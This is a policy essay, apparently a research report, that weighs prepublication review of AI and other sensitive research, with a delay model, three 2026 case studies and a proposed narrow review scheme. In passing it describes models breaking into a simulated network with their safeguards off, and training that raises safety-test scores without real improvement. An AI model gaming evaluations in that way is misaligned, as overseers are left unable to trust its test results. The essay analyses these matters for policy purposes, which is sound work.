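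The evidence supports the widespread view that the government classifies too much, especially among old records, but it does not show what percentage is overclassified. It is even less useful for estimating how often reviewers make unnecessary cuts to new technical papers. The appeals panel's decisions cannot be used for that estimate, because its rules in the eCFR bar appeals over information in prepublication review.

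### Successes that stay hidden

The main objection to drawing lessons from these cases is that the public record probably overrepresents failures. A failed attempt at secrecy may lead to a lawsuit or an angry memoir, but outsiders have nothing to study when secrecy succeeds. An extract from the Moynihan Commission's report, published online as *Secrecy* (2013), describes secrecy as a form of regulation whose extent and content the public cannot know.

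Declassified successes, such as the wartime plutonium letters and the attack on DES, correct for some of this bias. The Moynihan Commission gives other examples of long secrecy. The government acknowledged the National Reconnaissance Office, its spy-satellite agency, only in 1992. In 1995 it released VENONA, a collection of 1940s Soviet messages that American code-breakers had worked on.

These examples show that officials can keep technical work from the public for years or decades, but how much the secrecy achieved is still unknown, even for DES.

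Declassified successes are also a biased sample. Agencies choose much of what they release, and they have more reason to publicize a secret that helped the country than one they kept for no good reason. But their most valuable secrets may still be classified. Some failures stay hidden too, such as an unnoticed theft of a design or a paper whose author gave up after a bad review. It is hard to tell how far these biases cancel out.

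The objection is strongest against judgments about the benefits of secrecy. It is weaker against the findings on delay, since many of those figures come from agencies' own records and rules. It also doesn't change which kinds of leak prepublication review can stop. A better test would give independent investigators access to a random sample of reviewed manuscripts and have them estimate how much harm each cut had prevented and caused. No such study seems to be public.

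### When review worked best

Review worked best when the subject was narrow and the reviewers were experts, as in Gregory Breit's uranium subcommittee and the NSA's voluntary scheme. The Army's evaluators, by contrast, missed basic facts about the smart-card method they tried to suppress. But expertise does not settle every case. The biosecurity board, for example, split its vote on one of the bird flu papers.

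Secrecy lasted longer when few groups could make the same discovery. A reviewer has little control over the number of such groups, and it may grow while the work is secret, as it did in cryptography.

Authors' consent made review easier to enforce and discouraged unreasonable demands. But a voluntary plan can fail if one important group refuses, as Frédéric Joliot-Curie's did in 1939. Consent is also less meaningful when the author's employer needs contracts or licenses from the government requesting it.

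The evidence for short deadlines is mostly the clear harm that long reviews have done, since there is no good example of a system with short, binding deadlines. A deadline can also lead to a rushed restriction, as it may have done with the smart-card order. A deadline helps the author more if the paper can be published when the reviewer misses it, because the reviewer then needs a reason to stop publication and cannot block it by doing nothing.

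An end date also has to take effect without a new decision. Officials used to be able to mark a document to stay classified until the agency that had classified it decided to release it, and by 1992 they were marking 95 percent of newly classified documents this way. A 1995 order made most records over 25 years old subject to automatic declassification but allowed exemptions, and agencies planned to exempt more than half of an estimated 1.5 billion pages.

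A specific event can work better than a date for ending a publication delay, if everyone can tell when it has happened. For the physicists' papers, that event was the end of the war, and for the DNA screening paper it was the software updates. The cryptography findings of 2026 have no equally clear event.

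## What review would do to AI safety and capability research

Holding back a paper helps only until a rival gets the result another way, but it keeps the paper from everyone else for as long as the hold lasts. A simple calculation can show roughly how dangerous a finding must be for a hold to do more good than harm.

### A simple model of delay

Suppose a reviewer holds a paper for T months. Rivals, such as a hostile government or a criminal group, steal or rediscover the result at a steady monthly rate r, so the chance that they still lack it after t months is e^(−rt). Adding up these chances over the whole hold gives the expected number of months for which it keeps the result from them:

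months denied to rivals = (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

Defenders, meaning the people who would use the paper to prevent harm, lose all T months.

If r is 1/3, rivals need three months on average to reach the same result, which is about the lead over Chinese models that one of Reuters' sources described. A one-month hold, close to the Pentagon's target for technical papers, keeps the result from them for 0.85 months on average. A twelve-month hold raises that to only 2.95 months, and the twelfth month adds less than a day.

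Whether a hold is worthwhile depends on how much harm rivals would do with each month of access and how much defenders lose with each month of waiting. A one-month hold breaks even if the monthly harm is 1.18 times the monthly loss, and a twelve-month hold breaks even at 4.07 times. These figures assume that the reviewer holds only dangerous papers. If the reviewer holds every paper and only 5 percent are dangerous, defenders wait for 20 papers for each dangerous one, so the break-even ratios are 20 times as high.

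| Length of hold | Months denied to rivals | Break-even ratio of harm to loss, holding only dangerous papers | Break-even ratio, holding every paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.85 | 1.18 | 24 |
| 3 months | 1.90 | 1.58 | 32 |
| 6 months | 2.59 | 2.31 | 46 |
| 12 months | 2.95 | 4.07 | 81 |

The answer changes if rivals are slow to find a result themselves. If they needed 15 years on average, about as long as outsiders took to find the attack on DES, a twelve-month hold would keep the result from them for 11.6 months and break even at a ratio of 1.03.

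Nobody has measured these quantities for AI papers, so the inputs are only illustrative. The calculation also assumes that harm builds up at a steady rate, although one month of access to instructions for a pandemic virus could be enough for a catastrophe. It undervalues a hold during which defenders fix the weakness, because it assumes the paper is just as dangerous afterwards. On the other hand, it ignores papers that authors abandon because of review, and the chance that rivals learn from a hold where to look. Managed access, like the arrangement for the DNA screening paper, would reduce the harm a hold does because some defenders would have the details throughout.

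In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examined when publishing AI research helps defenders more than attackers. They argued that this depends on whether each side would get the knowledge anyway, how well each can use it, and whether a good fix exists and can spread. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because the maker can send a patch to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against simply copying that practice, since many harmful uses of AI exploit people and institutions, which are much harder to patch. For example, a paper on writing more convincing fraudulent messages might give banks little they could use. Delaying it would do defenders almost no harm, so a hold could be worthwhile even if it delayed attackers by only a few weeks.

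### Three publications under Pentagon rules

Three publications from 2026 illustrate what a reviewer might do. None had to go through Pentagon review, but suppose each did, with a target of 20 working days, referral to every interested agency, and no release until officials approved it.

#### OpenAI's training data

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), disclosed the perplexity scores of the company's base models, the versions before further tuning. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower score is better. Pachocki wanted AI developers to use it as a common measure for safety standards. He acknowledged that publishing the scores "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared standards was more urgent.

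An intelligence agency might object that the scores show foreign governments how fast the leading American companies are improving. Officials who opposed limits on AI development could also object on policy grounds, because Pachocki hoped the measure would help companies agree on how fast to proceed.

The most obvious cut would be the score of an unreleased internal model, and readers would lose fairly little without it. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) left that model out when they used OpenAI's data to estimate that the logarithm of perplexity had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025.

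Cutting all the recent scores would be much worse. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi, 2026) points out that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A reader who saw only those models would conclude that this kind of training had stalled, when it had just sped up. A reviewer could therefore make a paper misleading by removing true facts one at a time.

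Review would hurt outside evaluators, other companies, and governments trying to decide whether to slow AI development. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, explains that Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown in September left open how to measure the pace. Publication let critics test OpenAI's proposed measure, perplexity. Within days they noted that it ignores later stages of training and that scores are hard to compare because models divide up text differently. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the apparent acceleration might be partly an artifact of measurement.

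Rivals would gain some encouragement from the scores but would not learn how to train a better model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the scores as evidence that the first stage of training was still improving. A laboratory that had doubted this might spend more on that stage, but it would still have to work out how OpenAI had made the gains. Delaying publication by a month would therefore probably slow it very little.

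#### The British hacking test

On December 1, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, which had no planted way in. The models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Testers had turned off the safeguards that normally limit the models' help with hacking.

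Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. It also reports that a setup error gave the model a head start. If the paper had to pass review, OpenAI might object that the results could frighten customers, and a security agency might worry about giving attackers ideas. A reviewer would probably first cut the routes the models took through the network, and might then cut the time and cost of an attack. The reviewer might also cut the mention of the setup error because it was embarrassing or revealed how the test worked, but readers need that information to avoid overestimating the model.

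A reviewer would be right to withhold routes that used an unpatched flaw in a real product until the maker had fixed it, but not the overall result, because defenders could act on that at once. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defense agency, responded the same day. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), it told organizations to reduce what they expose to the internet. A review that met the Pentagon's target would have delayed the report until about the end of December. The NCSC had advised on the design of the institute's tests and could have issued its warning anyway, but without the evidence that made it convincing.

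Withholding the report would hardly slow rivals, because it describes what the models can do rather than how to build one, and another evaluator had already published similar evidence. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 39 percent of the hard challenges in one set of hacking tests, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An American reviewer could also have done little about a British government report, except perhaps ask OpenAI to restrict the institute's access to future models.

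#### Anthropic's alignment training

In May 2026 Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic published *Teaching Claude Why*, on how to train a model so that its good behavior carries over to new situations. In experiments with older Claude models, training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved test scores but did not improve behavior in separate audits.

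A security reviewer could object that a hostile developer might use the same method to give a model bad values. Anthropic's managers might worry about helping competitors build better products. Either could ask for cuts to the paper's descriptions of the training examples, amounts of data and test cases.

Another laboratory would need those details to repeat the work. Without them, readers would have to trust Anthropic's claim that the improvement was real. The finding about direct training is particularly useful to evaluators because it shows that a company can make a model look safe on a familiar test without making it much safer elsewhere. A reviewer who cut the test cases to stop developers from training on them would have a reasonable motive, but could give the cases to outside evaluators instead of hiding them from everyone.

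Delaying the paper might slow rivals mainly in making their models behave well. If the paper is published, a competitor could profit from a better-behaved model, and a malicious developer could learn something about shaping a model's values. Both risks seem small compared with the benefit of other companies adopting a training method that works.

In all three cases, review would probably have done more harm than good. The cases are not a random sample, since their publishers had already decided that the information was safe to release, but a real review system would have a similar selection if it covered only work that someone wanted to publish. AI companies already keep their most valuable training recipes secret, so such a system would mostly delay safety research and measurements of risk. It would do little to slow capability research inside the companies, where researchers can use a new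 method without publishing it.

### Review as part of a treaty

The best argument for wider compulsory review is that it could help enforce an international halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check that each other's researchers were obeying such a halt. It starts from a proposed treaty that would restrict research as well as computer chips, because better methods could otherwise cancel out limits on computing power.

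One of the 28 measures Scher lists would require the organizations and researchers most capable of breaking the rules to submit their results before publication. Inspectors would check each paper for prohibited research, perhaps using software to work faster. Another would require researchers to register their plans in advance. Scher thinks this would mainly prevent accidental violations, and would make it harder for deliberate violators to plead ignorance.

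A treaty would change the case for delaying publication because foreign laboratories would be under the same restrictions. Scher estimates that making the restricted research illegal could reduce total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If rediscovery slowed in proportion, a fall to 10 percent would raise the average time to rediscovery from three months to 30. A twelve-month hold would then keep a result from rivals for an average of 9.9 months instead of 2.95. Someone who believes superintelligence could kill everyone would also consider the harm from a dangerous paper far greater than any ordinary harm from delay.

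Prepublication review would be a minor part of enforcement. Scher ranks it eighth of twelve measures for monitoring known organizations, behind automated checks of their code and full-time auditors on site. A government running a secret project would not submit its papers for review, and Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most useful for such projects.

Some research would also be hard to detect. Scher cites an estimate that researchers used less computing power than eight H100s, a type of advanced AI chip, to develop about half the new methods in two well-known models. Larger experiments are easier to detect, and they are often necessary because ideas that work on a small scale may fail on a large one. As AI systems do more of the research, however, a secret project will need fewer human experts who might report it.

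Scher does not say which research a treaty should ban, and he warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate work. His study makes a reasonable case for review if countries agree to a halt. It gives much less support to review by one country alone, since foreign laboratories could continue the research.

### Committees with names and public logs

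In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes a way to restrict dangerous details without hiding the decision to restrict them. Authors would choose among four levels of disclosure: full publication, publication with cuts, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. Any restriction would need approval from a committee that would normally include the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert on the subject.

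To restrict material, the committee would have to describe who could misuse it and how, estimate the likely harm, consider ways to reduce that harm, choose a level of disclosure, and set a date or condition for reconsidering. Omitting any of these would itself be a reason to reject the restriction. A public log would show what kind of material the committee had withheld, when it would reconsider, and which members had signed. Anyone could challenge the decision before a second committee, and at least half of that committee's members would be new.

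This puts more of the burden on the person who wants secrecy than Pentagon review does. Naming the members also gives them a reason to consider the harm from withholding a paper as well as from releasing it. But the lead researcher would be judging their own work, and for less important claims a company's safety team could replace the outside expert. The committee has no deadline for its decision, and a restriction would not end automatically on its review date. Publishing members' names could also expose them to pressure from a company or a foreign intelligence service.

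Navaie's pilot study gives a good reason not to restrict safety research lightly. Of the ten alignment papers in the study, none cited an independent check of its main claim. Because the sample was small and coded by one person, the share of papers across the field that cite such a check could be well above zero. Still, the result suggests that outsiders already check too little of this research, and withholding methods would make checking harder.

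*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for what companies should publish about tests of whether AI models could help with chemical or biological weapons. Under this standard, a report should include an example question, the number of questions, the exact version of the model, any safeguards in use, how testers tried to get the best performance from the model, and the uncertainty in the results. It should also describe notable disagreements about what the results mean.

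If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the company gives it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that body in the public report. Readers then know that someone outside the company has seen the missing evidence. The standard covers how tests are reported, so a company could follow it and still run a poor test. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend the standard to hacking tests. The extended standard would protect some details that a reviewer might have cut from the British report, including the number of runs and the fact that the safeguards were off.

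Security researchers already have a custom called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a fix, often 90 days, and then publishes. The researcher usually controls the date, and publication is the normal outcome. This works well when someone finds a way around one company's safeguards, because that company can fix the problem. It works less well for a flaw in widely used encryption, because thousands of organizations may have to replace their systems.

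Coordinated disclosure also depends on voluntary cooperation. Poireault (2026), in *Researcher Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits*, interviewed a researcher who had published more than 30 working exploits without first reporting the flaws. A hold on publication could have protected users, but someone willing to ignore the custom of reporting flaws first might also ignore a voluntary government scheme.

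### The limits on reviewers

The government would struggle to find enough people who could judge AI research. Suppose an office can read 100 papers a month and receives 110. After a year, 120 papers are waiting, and a new one waits more than a month before anyone opens it. If AI systems help authors write more papers and submissions rise to 200 a month, the backlog after a year is 1,200 papers, and a new one waits twelve months. A rule meant to delay papers by a month could delay them by a year, even if the reviewers didn't slow down.

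Similar pressure already affects people who handle software flaws. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. The US government has a program, Gold Eagle, to coordinate the response to such discoveries. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts say that officials promised too much but that the program could help organizations decide what to fix first.

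Software could screen papers so that reviewers read only the ones it flags. Suppose 50 of 1,000 papers are dangerous, and a program flags 90 percent of the dangerous papers and 10 percent of the harmless ones. Reviewers would read 140 papers, 45 of them dangerous, and the other five dangerous papers would get through. If reviewers held all 140 for a month, the break-even ratio of harm to loss would be about 3.7, compared with 24 for holding all 1,000. Scher warns that AI reviewers of research code would also have to resist manipulation and do the job honestly. An author could rewrite a paper until the program passed it, much as spammers test messages against filters.

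AI can also shorten the time before someone else finds the result. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace at which people discover and exploit software flaws. If rivals needed an average of one month to rediscover a flaw, a three-month hold would keep it from them for less than one month on average.

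Attackers do not always need new research. In November, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed much of the fall in attackers' costs to hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used no new weaknesses. American review of unpublished papers would not have stopped those attacks, nor would it bind a foreign developer that posted its models and methods online.

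However, these attacks do not prove that openness favors defense. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) quotes an NCSC official who argued that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. If a hospital takes months to install a patch, publishing the flaw after two weeks may harm the hospital even though the software maker has released the patch. A reviewer would need to know whether a fix exists and how quickly users install fixes.

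Clearance and export-license rules could also keep foreign researchers in American laboratories from advising on a paper or even seeing their own team's results. Reviewing only a narrow technical passage would affect fewer people than reviewing a whole project.

The most serious danger is that a reviewer could use secrecy to hide bad news, such as a weakness in a model the government relies on. The United States already has a process for deciding which software flaws to keep secret so that it can use them to break into foreign computers. *After the Flood* (Daniel, 2026) argues that this process needs to change because AI is finding a growing number of flaws. If the officials who run it also controlled publication, they could use a safety rule to protect their own operations.

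Better security at AI companies would avoid some of these problems, because it would reduce theft by rivals without delaying any paper. If theft accounted for half of r in the first example, stopping it would double the rivals' average wait to six months, and a twelve-month hold would keep the result from them for an average of 5.2 months instead of 2.95. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways to improve security at these companies. It concludes that standards enforced by the government would provide the most protection against foreign states but place the greatest burden on the companies. Officials would need the staff to inspect companies and the power to penalize those that failed to meet the standards. Unlike prepublication review, such standards would protect training recipes that nobody intends to publish.

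### A narrow scheme

Review could still help with a small number of findings if it had strict limits. A workable version might have the following rules:

1. It covers only detailed instructions for breaking encryption or other systems in wide use, making a dangerous pathogen or toxin, or defeating the safeguards of a released AI model. The government publishes the list of subjects and cannot add to it without public notice.
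2. Authors submit only the passages that contain such instructions and can publish everything else immediately. Reviewers cannot cut test results, accounts of misbehavior by a model, or conclusions about risk.
3. Five people decide. Two come from government, and three are outside experts who work for neither the author's employer nor its competitors. An agency that might want to exploit the finding can advise them but has no vote.
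4. They have ten working days. If a majority has not voted for a hold by then, the author can publish.
5. To impose a hold, the majority must explain in writing how someone could misuse the passage, why defenders need more time, and why they believe rivals do not already have the result.
6. A hold lasts 30 days. The panel can renew it twice, after which it ends unless the government persuades a judge to extend it.
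7. Vetted defenders, including foreign experts, receive the details during the hold under an export license arranged in advance.
8. A public log lists each hold within 30 days, with its general subject, its end date and the names of the people who voted for it. Independent investigators check a random sample of the panel's decisions every year.

Companies that joined by signing an agreement would get the export license and advice on which important systems remained vulnerable. Voluntary participation would make the scheme easier to defend in court, but only if the government did not punish companies that refused, for example by delaying approval of their models.

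Under these rules, neither Pachocki's post nor the Anthropic paper would have contained anything that required submission. A similar American report on a hacking test could have appeared immediately, except for any steps that worked against an unpatched product. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in December 2026 would qualify for a hold. Organizations will need more than three months to replace their encryption, so the government would probably have to ask a judge for more time and show how the replacement was progressing.

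People who fear superintelligence could object that this scheme ignores the most dangerous research. A training method that halved the computing power needed for an advanced model might eventually do more harm than a flaw in one cipher. But companies already withhold many such methods for commercial reasons, and a review panel could not stop them from using their own methods. Stronger security would do more than review to keep these methods from rivals. If countries agreed to a halt, the scheme would need a much wider scope and many more staff.

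Automatically releasing a passage when the panel misses its deadline is risky, because a busy or divided panel could let an author publish something catastrophic, and no later decision could undo that. The risk is greatest in biology, where a single paper might contain instructions that stay dangerous for decades. For that subject, it would be reasonable for a missed deadline to send the passage to a judge instead of releasing it. Applying this exception to every subject would bring back the open-ended delays the deadline was meant to prevent.

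Officials might also widen the list of subjects, as George Davida feared when he opposed voluntary review of cryptography. The agreement could expire after two years unless both sides renewed it, though temporary security rules tend to last. The log would help outsiders notice if holds became more common, but it would also give attackers clues. A foreign laboratory could learn where to look from the words "widely used encryption" alone. The 30-day delay and broad categories would reduce this problem but not remove it.

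Authors would still have to recognize which passages were dangerous. Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson failed to in 1940, and an AI researcher without training in biology could make a similar mistake. The panel could offer quick, confidential advice before submission, and companies could screen drafts with software, but neither would catch everything. Requiring authors to submit every paper would catch more dangerous passages but delay the large majority of papers, which contain none.
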